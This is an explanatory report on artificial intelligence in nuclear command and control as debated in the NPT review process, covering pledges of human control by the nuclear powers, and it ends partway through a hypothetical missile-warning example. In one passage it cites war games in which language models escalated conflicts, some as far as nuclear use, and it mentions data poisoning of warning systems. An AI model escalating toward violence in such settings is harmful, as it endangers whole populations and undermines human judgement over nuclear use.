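# Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology in the NPT Review Process and the P5 Process

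## The treaty, its review meetings, and AI in nuclear command and control

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement on who may hold nuclear weapons and on what terms. It has been in force since 1970 and has 191 states parties, counting North Korea, whose 2003 withdrawal remains legally contested. The parties meet about every five years to review how the treaty is working. Since 2022 they have also argued at these meetings about artificial intelligence (AI), especially its role in the systems through which leaders learn of a nuclear attack and order a strike.

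### The bargain

The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state and has promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan have nuclear weapons but never joined the treaty, so a promise agreed among its parties would not cover them.

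In exchange, the non-nuclear-weapon states got a recognised right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checking that they divert no material to weapons. They also got a commitment from all parties, in Article VI, to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. Diplomats call disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful use the treaty's three "pillars".

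One side of this exchange is easier to check than the other. IAEA inspectors can visit a reactor and account for its fuel, but Article VI has no deadline, no target number of warheads and no inspectorate. In 1995, when the treaty's first 25 years were up, the parties extended it indefinitely. MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026*, an explainer from an Indian defence institute, argues that this secured the treaty's future and also fixed an unequal bargain in place. Since then the non-nuclear-weapon states have had no expiry date to bargain with, which is one reason they put so much effort into the review meetings. When the 2026 conference closed, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the nuclear-weapon states that they were wrong to expect others to keep their side of the bargain regardless of progress on Article VI, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without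 Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

### How the parties review the treaty

Article VIII, paragraph 3, provides for a conference every five years to review the treaty's operation. Before each one, a Preparatory Committee holds three annual sessions to settle the agenda and the officers and to go through the arguments in advance. The Review Conference lasts four weeks. It opens with a general debate and then divides the work among three Main Committees, which follow the pillars fairly closely. Main Committee I covers disarmament and security assurances (promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none), Main Committee II covers non-proliferation and regional questions, and Main Committee III covers peaceful uses. Each can set up subsidiary bodies for narrower subjects. The committee chairs draft reports from the discussion, and the conference president, who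 has always come from a non-nuclear-weapon state, combines them into a single draft outcome document.

Much of the argument takes place on paper. A state or group that wants its position or its preferred wording on record submits a working paper, which binds nobody, its sponsors included. The reference numbers look forbidding but are simple to decode: NPT/CONF.2026/PC.III/WP.35 is the thirty-fifth working paper from the third Preparatory Committee session before the 2026 conference. (It concerns emerging technologies, and it came from the Stockholm Initiative, a group of non-nuclear-weapon states.)

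When a Preparatory Committee cannot agree on substance, its chair usually issues a summary on their own authority. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reports that none of the 2023, 2024 and 2025 sessions reached a substantive outcome. In 2023, Russia and Iran objected even to the chair's factual summary, which, against precedent, stayed out of the official documents. The 2024 chair published "reflections" instead.

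The draft rules of procedure in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Materials related to the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) allow a vote on matters of substance, but only after "every effort" to reach consensus. If that effort fails, the president must put off any vote for 48 hours and keep trying for agreement. A decision then needs a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, which must include a majority of all the states taking part. If all 191 parties attended and voted, 128 of them could pass a text over the objections of all five nuclear-weapon states.

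In practice the parties decide by consensus, which, as MP-IDSA points out, gives each of them an effective veto. They probably do so because a disarmament text that the nuclear-weapon states had voted against would have little influence on them. Of the eleven conferences so far, those of 1975, 1985, 1995, 2000 and 2010 adopted an agreed document, while those of 1980, 1990, 2005 and the last three, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, did not. The 2015 conference broke down over a proposed Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and the 2022 conference over Russia's objection to wording connected with the war in Ukraine. Neither dispute concerned AI, but wording on AI that no party opposes can still be lost if a dispute over something else blocks the whole document. The next conference is due in 2031.

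A failed conference changes no one's legal obligations. It does mean that delegates go on citing older promises, and the 2026 agenda instructed each Main Committee to take three sets of them into account:

- The 1995 package accompanied the indefinite extension. It included principles for disarmament, a decision to strengthen the review process and a resolution on the Middle East.
- The 2000 Final Document contained 13 "practical steps" towards disarmament, among them a test ban, negotiations on fissile material (the explosive ingredient of a bomb) and the eventual elimination of arsenals.
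- The 2010 Action Plan has 64 points across all three pillars.

The Action Plan is still the last substantive outcome the parties have agreed. They therefore have no agreed language on AI, and any party that wants some must get every other party to accept it.

### From sensor to order

The AI dispute concerns nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and systems that detect an attack, inform leaders, and carry and authenticate orders to nuclear forces. Much of it is secret, and governments define it differently. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) note that in China the term refers mainly to software and applications for command systems, while the US definition covers the whole infrastructure for awareness, planning,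 decision-making and directing forces.

The American arrangement is the best documented. Vice Admiral Richard Correll described parts of it to senators in October 2025, before taking over US Strategic Command, which plans and conducts American nuclear operations. His written answers, in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, show how a warning moves through the system.

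First, satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine and radars track the object in flight. US Space Command manages these sensors worldwide. The second step is to assess whether the signal is real and whether it amounts to an attack. The North American Aerospace Defense Command is responsible for aerospace warning, and Strategic Command for missile threat assessment. Third, the president receives advice from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the principal military adviser, and from Strategic Command. Asked what should go into a recommendation to use strategic forces, Correll listed factors that sensors do not measure: the president's objectives, the state of the forces, the consequences of acting and of not acting, and the effect on the vital interests of the country and its allies.

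The president alone makes the decision. The last step is to transmit the order. Communications from the president to the commanders normally pass through the Chairman, and the crews who operate the weapons must be able to confirm that an order is genuine before carrying it out.

Other countries arrange the steps differently. In India, only a political council can authorise nuclear use, on the advice of a separate executive council. Russia's nuclear doctrine of November 2024 lists receiving data on a ballistic missile launch among its conditions for nuclear use, which ties the first step fairly directly to the fourth.

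Nuclear command and control may have to work very fast. The United States keeps the option of launching its land-based missiles on warning, before the attacking warheads explode. Experts call this "launch on warning" or "launch under attack", and often confuse the two. Neighbouring countries have even less time. After Indian cruise missiles struck Pakistani air bases in May 2025, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

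### Where AI could enter

Su and colleagues sort the possible uses of AI into strategic warning, targeting and decision support. Warning covers the sensors and part of the assessment. Decision support covers the steps from assessment through advice, and includes communications. Targeting is mostly outside the chain, because military staffs select targets and write plans long before any alarm.

There is little public evidence that AI is actually used in nuclear command and control, and there is less for systems closer to the leader than for those closer to the sensors. Existing US early-warning systems are already semi-automated, with machines detecting and tracking possible launches and human operators interpreting the results (Agahi, 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce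 false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon was seeking AI to reduce confusion in missile defence. According to Agahi, the plan is to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Neither project is strictly a nuclear command programme, but missile defence and nuclear warning both depend on first identifying what is in the sky.

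The evidence on the later steps is mostly statements of intent. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said that AI would improve decision-making in NC3 but must never make the decisions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. In TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*, Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara of the Air Force staff likewise promised that a human being, the president, will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

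In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, the defence analysts Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in June that the Pentagon's nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They mentioned continuing work on using AI for cybersecurity within NC3.

Less is known about the others. The commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces said in December 2024 that his service was introducing AI to automate some routine operations, but that the technology was not yet fully worked out. He called replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons "currently impractical", which does not rule it out later. The British defence ministry told Parliament in 2025 that it was researching the risks of AI in sensitive applications. China is building a layered network of warning radars and satellites, but Su and colleagues found no evidence directly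 linking AI to that effort. Governments keep much about these systems secret, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that there is no link.

### The hopes and the fears

The case for AI is strongest in analyzing data from warning sensors. These sensors collect more data than analysts can read in a crisis, and software could sift it faster. It could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. It could also flag odd readings that point to a broken sensor, since technical faults caused several past false alarms. Countries frequently test missiles and launch rockets, so developers have real examples for training the software. If analysis took seconds instead of minutes, leaders might have more time to decide how to respond.

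The first dispute is over whether faster analysis would really give a leader more time to decide. It would do so only if the time saved were not lost elsewhere. A government that believes its rival can find and destroy its missiles more quickly may decide to launch sooner, on less evidence, and Su and colleagues think that fear of falling behind could push states towards this posture. The same technology could then leave everyone with less time to decide. The outcome depends on what rivals do with their own systems, which no laboratory test can establish.

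False warnings are the most familiar fear. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko system reported incoming American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. The incident can be used to argue for or against automation. A better system might not have raised the alarm, but Petrov might have been less willing to doubt a system he trusted more. Planners also worry about missing a real attack, which gives them a motive to automate further.

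Agahi seems right that AI may be good at detecting a launch and still be poor at telling whether the launch is a threat, because the second task depends on politics and military context. Data is also scarcest for that task. There have been few nuclear crises and no nuclear missile attack, so every alarm of such an attack has been false and AI has no true one to learn from. One suggested substitute is the large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which learns from text. Su and colleagues cite studies and war games in which such models showed a potential to escalate conflicts, some as far as nuclear use. One of the main studies they rely on dates from 2024, and developers have long since replaced the models of that time. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how a current system would behave, but they do show that somebody would need to test it for escalation.

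Automation bias is over-reliance on machine advice, in which people come to accept a machine's output uncritically and mistake it for their own judgement. Agahi sees a warning in the 2026 war against Iran, in which US forces used AI to analyse intelligence and find targets, and a strike on a school in Minab on 28 February killed more than 150 people. The comparison is loose, since picking targets in a conventional campaign differs from judging a nuclear alarm. It is still relevant to whether people check the basis for a machine's assessment, and an officer with ten minutes to judge a nuclear alarm has less chance to check than a targeting cell with a day.

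The last fear is that an adversary could interfere by corrupting the data a system learns from ("data poisoning"), breaking into the networks that carry warnings, or attacking the satellites. Correll, by then in charge of Strategic Command, said in GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* that the United States must protect the integrity of the information behind its operational decisions. AI can also do damage from outside NC3. In 2024 and 2025 Ukrainian forces used AI-guided drones on a large scale, and drones of this kind hit Russian early-warning radar sites. Rules about AI inside Russia's command system would not have prevented those strikes.

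These fears are based on older automation, conventional war and reasoning about incentives, not on any publicly known nuclear incident involving modern AI. This is a reasonable basis for caution, but it cannot be used to quantify the danger.

### In, on and out of the loop

Most official responses to these worries centre on keeping a human "in the loop". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* takes its definition from a 2012 US Defense Department text on weapon systems. A human is in the loop if a person must select and authorise the target before the system can engage it. A human is on the loop if the system can act without that permission but a person supervises and can stop it. If nobody can authorise the target or stop the system, the human is out of the loop.

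These terms come from debates about conventional weapons, where one operator controls one machine, and they fit NC3 badly. If software discards radar tracks that it rates as harmless and an officer can restore them, the officer is on the loop. If another program then merges the remaining reports into a single threat rating that no one reviews before it reaches the advisers, humans are out of the loop at that step. The president, who must authorise any launch, is in the loop. A government could call the whole arrangement "human in the loop", although the label would be accurate only for the final step.

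All five nuclear-weapon states have endorsed some form of human control, though their wording differs. There are no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and as of July 2026 the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle into practice. Su and colleagues report an objection, from the US debate on conventional weapons, that the phrase "in the loop" suggests a person in constant contact with a weapon from launch to impact, which is close to impossible. Some American officials prefer to speak of human judgement.

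### Risk reduction and disarmament

Risk reduction covers measures that make nuclear use less likely without necessarily reducing the number of weapons. Disarmament reduces the number, eventually to zero. In 2023, the chair of a working group on the review process proposed a standard reporting form for the nuclear-weapon states that listed the two separately. It had one entry for measures against unintended, unauthorised or accidental use, another for "de-alerting" (making weapons less ready for immediate launch), and a third for weapons and delivery systems dismantled. A state could therefore report extensive risk reduction without having dismantled anything. The working group never reached consensus on its recommendations. Risk-reduction measures also sometimes face opposition. Correll, for example, told the senators that he opposed lowering the alert level of American land-based missiles.

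A promise to keep nuclear use under human control is a risk-reduction measure. A government can keep it without retiring any warheads, and even while building more. Smaller arsenals do not automatically make a launch less likely either, since a state with few missiles may worry more about losing them to a first strike and be quicker to fire. Article VI covers disarmament and an end to the arms race, and the parties have never agreed on whether a measure that only lowers the risk of use should count towards it.

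## The "responsible practices" agenda of France, the United Kingdom and the United States

France, the United Kingdom and the United States, known as the P3 when they act together, accept that risk reduction does not replace the duty to disarm, but call it a complementary and necessary step. They set out this position in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a three-page working paper dated 29 July, three days before that year's Review Conference opened in New York. The paper's symbol, NPT/CONF.2020/WP.70, refers to 2020 because the conference was due to meet that year before the pandemic delayed it.

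The paper mostly lists what the three governments think a nuclear-weapon state should do while it still has nuclear weapons. One item is a promise of human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Diplomats have quoted this promise in debates about AI ever since, although the paper never uses the term "artificial intelligence".

### The list

The agenda has fourteen numbered measures, five on disarmament and arms control and nine on risk reduction, with general principles before and after them. Few of the measures were new. Six contain the word "continue", and several more describe policies the three governments already had.

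| Principle or practice, in order | New, restated or critical |
|---|---|
| Opening: the three are "responsible custodians" of nuclear weapons, and a nuclear war cannot be won | Restates the five powers' joint statement of January 2022; criticises Russia by name |
| Disarmament i: limit nuclear competition through reciprocal, verifiable treaties and less formal measures | Restatement |
| ii: support the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and hold no test explosions of any size | Restatement |
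| iii: ask others to stop producing fissile material for weapons, and negotiate a treaty to end production | Restatement; implied criticism of China |
| iv: give security assurances to non-nuclear-weapon states and honour them | Restatement; implied criticism of Russia, which gave Ukraine assurances in 1994 |
| v: study how to eliminate arsenals verifiably | Restatement |
| Risk reduction, general: reject nuclear rhetoric meant to coerce, intimidate or blackmail | Criticism of Russia |
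| General: nuclear weapons serve defence and deterrence, with use only in "extreme circumstances of self-defence" | Restates the January statement and national doctrines |
| Risk reduction i: preserve the record of non-use since 1945 | Restates a general aim |
| ii: hold talks among nuclear-armed states, and between them and others | Restatement |
| iii: be open about policy, doctrine, budgets and modernisation plans | Restatement; implied criticism of China |
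| iv: target no other state's territory | Restatement |
| v: keep a deliberate process that gives leaders enough time in a crisis | Existing practice, by the P3's account |
| vi: keep weapons safe, secure and under "positive control" | Restatement |
| vii: keep human control over nuclear use | Existing policy, by the P3's account; apparently new as a joint promise to NPT parties |
| viii: improve secure communication channels among the five capitals | An offer, and the nearest thing to a new proposal |
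| ix: continue research and talks on verifying disarmament | Restatement |
| Closing: support the IAEA, help with civil nuclear power, build a broad coalition | Restatement |

The paper doesn't name China, so readers had to infer the criticism of it, which the context made fairly easy. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 1st meeting* (2022), Belgium used the disarmament committee's debate on 4 August to urge China to declare a formal halt to producing fissile material for weapons. The American delegate complained of China's "excessive nuclear opacity".

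The P3 themselves did not comfortably meet every item. The United States had signed the test-ban treaty but never ratified it. The item on openness leaves out warhead numbers, although the French and American delegates both gave their countries' numbers that week (fewer than 300 for France, and 3,750 for the United States as of September 2020). The promise to give leaders enough time to decide is hard to reconcile with the American option of launching missiles on warning, and the paper does not specify how much time is enough.

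The item on human control had a precedent in the British defence ministry's AI strategy of June 2022. According to the Arms Control Association, the ministry promised to maintain "human political control" of the country's nuclear weapons however it used AI, and encouraged other nuclear-weapon states to promise the same. The P3's wording was apparently broader, covering "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use.

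The list does not include warhead cuts, deadlines, lower alert levels or a promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Non-nuclear-weapon states asked for all of these in the debate on 4 August.

### What the paper was for

On 3 January 2022 the leaders of the five nuclear-weapon states issued a joint statement that called avoiding war among themselves and reducing strategic risks their "foremost responsibilities" (P5 2022). The five also submitted a joint working paper to the conference, *Strategic risk reduction* (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). But in February Russia invaded Ukraine, and the European Union told the conference that President Putin had threatened to use nuclear weapons and raised alert levels.

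The P3 wanted to preserve the January statement but believed Russia had broken it, so they presented their own conduct as the way to carry it out. The UK government's *Joint ministerial statement by the UK, US and France* (2022), issued on the conference's opening day, describes the working paper as illustrating how the three governments will put the January statement into effect. The ministers also called on Russia to recommit to the January statement "in words and deeds".

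The second purpose was to contrast the P3, which called themselves responsible custodians, with Russia, whose nuclear rhetoric and behaviour they called "irresponsible and dangerous". The American delegate, Adam Scheinman, extended the contrast to China on 4 August. He said the United States did not use nuclear weapons to advance an expansionist policy, was not developing nuclear-armed hypersonic weapons, or ballistic or cruise missiles with both nuclear and conventional roles, and kept no nuclear-armed land-based missiles outside its territory. He added that two other nuclear-weapon states could not claim the same. These tests were convenient for the United States, because limiting the last one to land-based missiles left out the American nuclear bombs stored in Europe.

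There was also an invitation. The P3 asked "all relevant states" to join their moratoriums on test explosions and fissile material, encouraged others to match their openness, and offered to work out elements of risk reduction that the whole conference could endorse. It is doubtful that they expected Russia to accept, given that the paper's first paragraph condemns its war. The more likely audience was the non-nuclear-weapon states, whom the P3 wanted to judge nuclear powers by their behaviour as well as by their progress on disarmament. Some refused outright. The Palestinian delegate replied that it was not the conference's job to assess whether nuclear-weapon states were acting responsibly, because the mere existence of the weapons was irresponsible. (That objection gets a section of its own later.)

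### What happened to it from 2023 to 2026

The accusation of irresponsible rhetoric spread further in NPT meetings than any other part of the agenda. Dee (2025), in *Nuclear Responsibilities and the NPT*, traces the phrase "irresponsible nuclear rhetoric" to P3 statements at the 2022 conference. The three states repeated it in 2023 and 2024, and many non-nuclear-weapon states, especially NATO members, then took it up. Dee counted 330 uses of "responsible" and related words at the 2025 Preparatory Committee. Of these, 34 were "irresponsible", and all but a handful of those 34 referred to Russia's rhetoric.

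The commitment to human control has also gained support outside the NPT. In 2024, a summit in South Korea on responsible military AI produced a "Blueprint for Action" that repeats the P3's wording almost exactly. The P3 endorsed it, as did Pakistan, which is not a party to the NPT. South Korea later put the number of endorsing states at 63. No other item on the 2022 list seems to have been as successful, probably because this one requires little of governments and appeals to people who disagree about everything else in the paper.

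At the 2025 Preparatory Committee, the three states used the language of responsibility differently. In a paper on the test ban, France called itself a "responsible" and even an "exemplary" nuclear-weapon state. Britain called itself a "responsible nuclear nation" and Russia an "irresponsible nuclear weapons state". The United States continued the agenda under the second Trump administration. Its delegates declared their commitment to responsible behaviour, said that not all nuclear-weapon states had shown it, and told China to "demonstrate responsibility" by being more open.

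At the 2026 Review Conference, Britain delivered a joint P3 statement in Main Committee I, recorded in an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026). In nearly the same words as in 2022, the three states repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won, that nuclear weapons should serve defensive purposes, and that they would maintain human control. They then added that AI should never make the "ultimate decision to employ nuclear weapons". According to the Arms Control Association, the American national report also promises a human "in the loop" in all cases, both for informing the president's decisions and for executing them, and the French report cites the 2022 commitment.

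The P3 also added proposals for negotiation. They called on all five nuclear-weapon states to join multilateral talks on strategic stability, and suggested a system for notifying one another of ballistic missile and space launches, as well as measures to help detect nuclear tests of any yield. They also backed discussing each nuclear-weapon state's national report once in every review cycle. These proposals are more specific than most of the 2022 list. For example, a state can tell whether it has received a launch notification, but nobody can check from outside whether a leader has had "sufficient time".

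The joint statement did not mention the test-ban treaty by name, a treaty on fissile material or the security assurances, and it did not criticize Russia or China by name. Group statements were limited to eight minutes, so an omission does not prove a change of policy. In its own speech, the United States still cited its moratorium on fissile material and criticized Russia and China directly. The omission of the test-ban treaty is more suggestive of a change. France and the United Kingdom have ratified it but the United States has not, and Belgium told the same meeting that it was alarmed by "statements about the resumption of testing". The P3 endorsed a "zero yield standard", which would rule out nuclear test explosions of any size, but did not mention the treaty that would make it law.

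The P3's version also changed the wording slightly, from "foremost" responsibilities in the five powers' January 2022 text to "serious responsibilities".

Reactions were mixed. Spain welcomed the P3's commitment to strategic talks and hoped that all nuclear-weapon states would adopt it. South Korea praised the three for presenting their national reports at events where other delegations could ask questions. But New Zealand's delegate, speaking shortly before the American delegate again promised "responsible behavior", told the nuclear-weapon states that they should make progress on dialogue and confidence-building "not least to substantiate their claims to being responsible".

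### China's standard: no first use

China first replied on the day of Scheinman's speech. Ding Tongbing told the United States that in pointing one finger at China, it was pointing four back at itself. He listed its refusal to rule out using nuclear weapons first, its new low-yield weapons, its missile defences, its nuclear weapons stationed abroad, and its plan to share naval reactors with states that have no nuclear weapons. He called China's own strategy "highly responsible" and the most predictable of the five. He was answering the speech rather than the working paper, but his view of who behaves responsibly was the opposite of the paper's.

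The next day, China's disarmament ambassador proposed a different test in *Statement by H.E. Amb. LI Song on Nuclear Disarmament* (Li, 2022). He called on all five states to adopt no first use, a pledge never to use nuclear weapons except in reply to a nuclear attack, and to make it binding on one another by treaty. He also rejected the "hypocritical practices" of stoking confrontation while calling for risk reduction, and argued that no single approach to reducing risk could fit every country. He listed AI, missile defence, outer space and cyberspace as subjects for talks among the five.

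China's position had hardly moved by 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I* (2026) repeats the call for a no-first-use treaty and asks all five nuclear-weapon states to declare publicly that they do not seek to keep nuclear weapons permanently. It also complains about an unnamed "nuclear superpower" and demands that openness remain voluntary.

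No first use is more demanding than anything in the P3's paper. The phrase "extreme circumstances of self-defence" lets each government decide that a conventional attack is extreme enough, and the United States keeps that option partly to reassure its allies. But outsiders cannot verify China's pledge, a leader could abandon it in a crisis, and it does not limit the number of weapons. In 2022 Belgium described China as the only nuclear-weapon state still expanding its arsenal. Each side has in effect proposed a standard that it already claims to meet and its rival does not, with China falling short on openness and fissile material and the P3 on first use.

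### Russia's objections

Russia objected to being accused and criticized other states in turn. In 2022, *Statement by Mr. Andrei Belousov, Deputy Head of the Russian Delegation* answered "anti-Russian statements" by accusing the speakers of trying to blame Russia alone for worsening security and declining trust. Russian delegates also called it a priority to bring Britain and France into multilateral disarmament talks, according to *Status*, an account of the conference by the PIR Center, a Russian think tank. Kondratenkov (2024), in *The International Security and Strategic Stability Situation Continues to Degrade*, demanded that the United States withdraw its nuclear weapons from Europe, where he said they increased strategic risks. In 2025 Russia called the countries that host these weapons "irresponsible".

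Russia also made its most substantial argument in 2025. Replying to Western criticism on 1 May, its delegation said that Russia's "warning signals" were fully in line with the logic of deterrence, and that the West was misrepresenting them as threats to demonise Russia. The argument has some force. All five nuclear-weapon states deter by letting others believe that they might use their weapons, and Dee concedes that the line between responsible and irresponsible rhetoric is subjective. But the P3 objected in 2022 to rhetoric intended for coercion. Russia was issuing its warnings while invading a country to which it had given security assurances, and only a very broad idea of deterrence would cover that.

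At the 2026 conference, Russia claimed credit for initiating the January 2022 joint statement and accused the three Western powers of moving away from it. In a message that Russia circulated at the conference, President Putin called his country "a responsible State Party to the NPT". Davis (2026), in *Russia Concerned About Upcoming NPT Review*, had argued in March that Russian officials were trying to shift responsibility for their own nuclear behaviour onto the West. Even so, Russia promises in its national report that human judgment will play a decisive role in its nuclear affairs. It has been willing to make a pledge similar to one of the P3's, provided it does so in its own name.

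### Research on nuclear responsibility

Scholars were using this language well before the P3 adopted it. *The Nuclear Responsibilities Primer* (Spilman, Cervasio et al., 2024), written for the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a London think tank, surveys the literature. The starting point is an old idea in international relations scholarship, that the strongest states bear more of the duty to keep the peace. In 2012, Mlada Bukovansky and co-authors developed this idea into a theory of "special responsibilities", obligations that differ from state to state because states are equal in law but unequal in power. Scott Sagan had already described disarmament in 2009 as a responsibility shared by nuclear and non-nuclear states.

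Other writers tried to specify good conduct. Amelia Morgan and Heather Williams offered a framework in 2018 for assessing American and Russian behaviour. Michael Krepon wrote about norms of "responsible nuclear stewardship" in 2019. In 2020, Nina Tannenwald wrote about a regime of restraint and responsibility for a world without much arms control. Scholars have also studied responsibility as a claim to status, and much of this work is about India, which has wanted to be accepted as a responsible nuclear power.

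BASIC began its own programme with the University of Birmingham in 2016. In *Nuclear Responsibilities*, Brixey-Williams and Wheeler (2020) argue that a "chronic culture of blame" dominates discussion of nuclear weapons, feeding distrust and holding back risk reduction and disarmament. They propose a structured dialogue in which governments try to see themselves as others see them and work towards a shared understanding of each government's responsibilities. They tested a prototype between 2018 and 2020.

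The important distinction in this work is between having responsibilities and being responsible. Governments can usefully discuss the first, but discussion of the second tends to become an argument about who deserves the title, so BASIC advised the British government against calling itself a "responsible nuclear weapon state". The 2022 working paper follows that advice only in part. Most of its items concern conduct, as the researchers would want, but "responsible custodians" closely resembles the phrase BASIC discouraged, and the criticism of Russia assigns blame, however well deserved. Brazilian officials have rejected the whole idea, calling responsible possession an oxymoron and objecting to a "monopoly of responsibility".

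The best argument for the approach is that it can work when treaties cannot. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. A government can adopt a responsible practice immediately, without negotiations or a legislative vote, and Spilman and colleagues argue that well-developed ideas of responsibility can build norms of restraint where binding agreements are missing. Publishing a standard also lets critics hold the states that published it to their word, as New Zealand did in 2026. States on all sides already use the language of responsibility, and in 2025 they referred to "collective" responsibilities about as often as to the "special" responsibilities of the nuclear-weapon states.

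The diplomats who are supposed to benefit do not always see it that way. One told Dee that nuclear responsibilities were "our greatest bugbear" and that the words only deepened divisions. Dee also found that states rarely explain what they mean by responsible conduct. She still thinks the approach is worth pursuing. She proposes that governments first examine their own use of the language, then form a group of interested states, hold small discussions, report back to all NPT parties and persist over several years. Dee, who wrote the paper for a workshop hosted by the British Foreign Office in September 2025, suggests Britain as a natural leader of the coalition, which would also need non-nuclear-weapon states from different regions. Britain would have to persuade them that the exercise was no longer mainly about Russia.

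## What the promises of human control cover

A promise of human control may cover only a leader's decision to order a nuclear strike, or it may also cover the warnings and advice that come before the order and the steps that carry it out. The nuclear-weapon states differ in how much of this process their promises cover. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association and Kimball, 2026) collects most of the official wording.

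| Who and when | Core wording |
|---|---|
| Britain, defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
| P3, working paper, July 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
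| China, white paper, November 2025 | humans "take the ultimate responsibility"; "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" |
| Russia, national report, before 27 April 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (unofficial translation) |
| United States, national report, by 30 April 2026 | keeps a human "in the loop" in all cases, both for informing the president's decisions to start or stop nuclear use and for carrying them out |
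| P3, joint statement, 1 May 2026 | repeats the 2022 wording and adds that the ultimate decision "should never be delegated to artificial intelligence" |

### How the wordings differ

The P3 formula is the broadest of these promises because "informing" extends it to the warning systems and "executing" extends it to the transmission of the order. How much it covers in practice depends on which actions count as "critical". In October 2025, Su and colleagues found that no government, nuclear-armed or not, had fully specified which actions must stay under human control.

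The 2022 formula covers what comes before and after the decision but leaves the decision itself implicit. The P3 filled that gap with their new sentence in 2026. Kimball (2026), in *The CTBT at 30*, gives only the month, May, and names France as the issuer. In the United Nations transcript, the British delegate reads the statement out. The United States (2026) dated its speech at the same meeting 1 May, so the P3 statement was also made that day.

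The P3 wrote "should" in the new sentence where they had earlier written "will", so the sentence reads more like a rule proposed for every nuclear-armed state than a pledge about their own forces. It also rules out only delegation, and a president who nearly always follows an AI system's recommendations to strike has not formally delegated the decision.

In 2022 the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration's 2026 report keeps a human in the loop for informing and executing those decisions but drops the words "all actions critical to." The change may not matter. It could make the promise broader, because it is no longer limited to critical actions, or narrower, because one person somewhere in the process of informing the president might now be enough. Unlike the other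 statements, both versions explicitly cover decisions to stop using nuclear weapons as well as to start.

In its 2025 defence authorisation law, Congress chose a narrower version that covers launching nuclear weapons but not warning of an attack. The law declares it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions.

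The Biden–Xi sentence is the only one of these commitments that China has made jointly with another nuclear-weapon state. The two presidents agreed on it in Lima, and both governments published it. It is also the narrowest, since it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons and not the steps before or after it. Shanahan, a retired American general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, cites the agreement in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or executing a launch. His reading is a little generous, because the presidents did not mention execution.

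China's white paper makes a broader but vaguer promise. It applies to "all relevant weapons systems" rather than to nuclear weapons specifically, and its stated purpose is to prevent "unauthorized actions". That would include a machine or a junior officer firing without permission, but not necessarily a leader giving permission on bad advice. China's declared nuclear policy, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), includes improving early warning, command and control, and rapid response, where bad advice could enter.

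*Messages from Moscow* (2026), a commentary from just before the Review Conference, called Russia's line encouraging, and its author knew of no earlier Russian statement like it. Russia's report also repeats that the president takes the decision to use nuclear weapons. In one translation, the top leadership exercises strict "oversight", and in another strict "control", probably because the Russian word *kontrol* can mean either. Russia presents human involvement as something it already ensures, and as a constant "against the backdrop of technological progress", but the passage doesn't mention AI by name.

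### One missile warning, step by step

A hypothetical example shows how much these differences matter. Suppose that one night a nuclear-weapon state's satellites detect four bright heat sources over a rival's missile fields. The software in this example does more than any government has publicly admitted to.

1. **Sensor fusion.** A program combines the satellite data with data from ground radar. The radar shows nothing, but missiles this early in flight would still be below its horizon. The program can treat the empty radar screen as evidence against an attack or as no evidence at all. Its designers made that choice years ago, and nobody on duty knows about it. The program reports four probable missiles.
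2. **Threat assessment.** Another program compares the four tracks with past launches and recent intelligence on the rival's forces. It concludes, with high confidence, that this is an attack. An officer has two minutes to confirm the assessment, and does.
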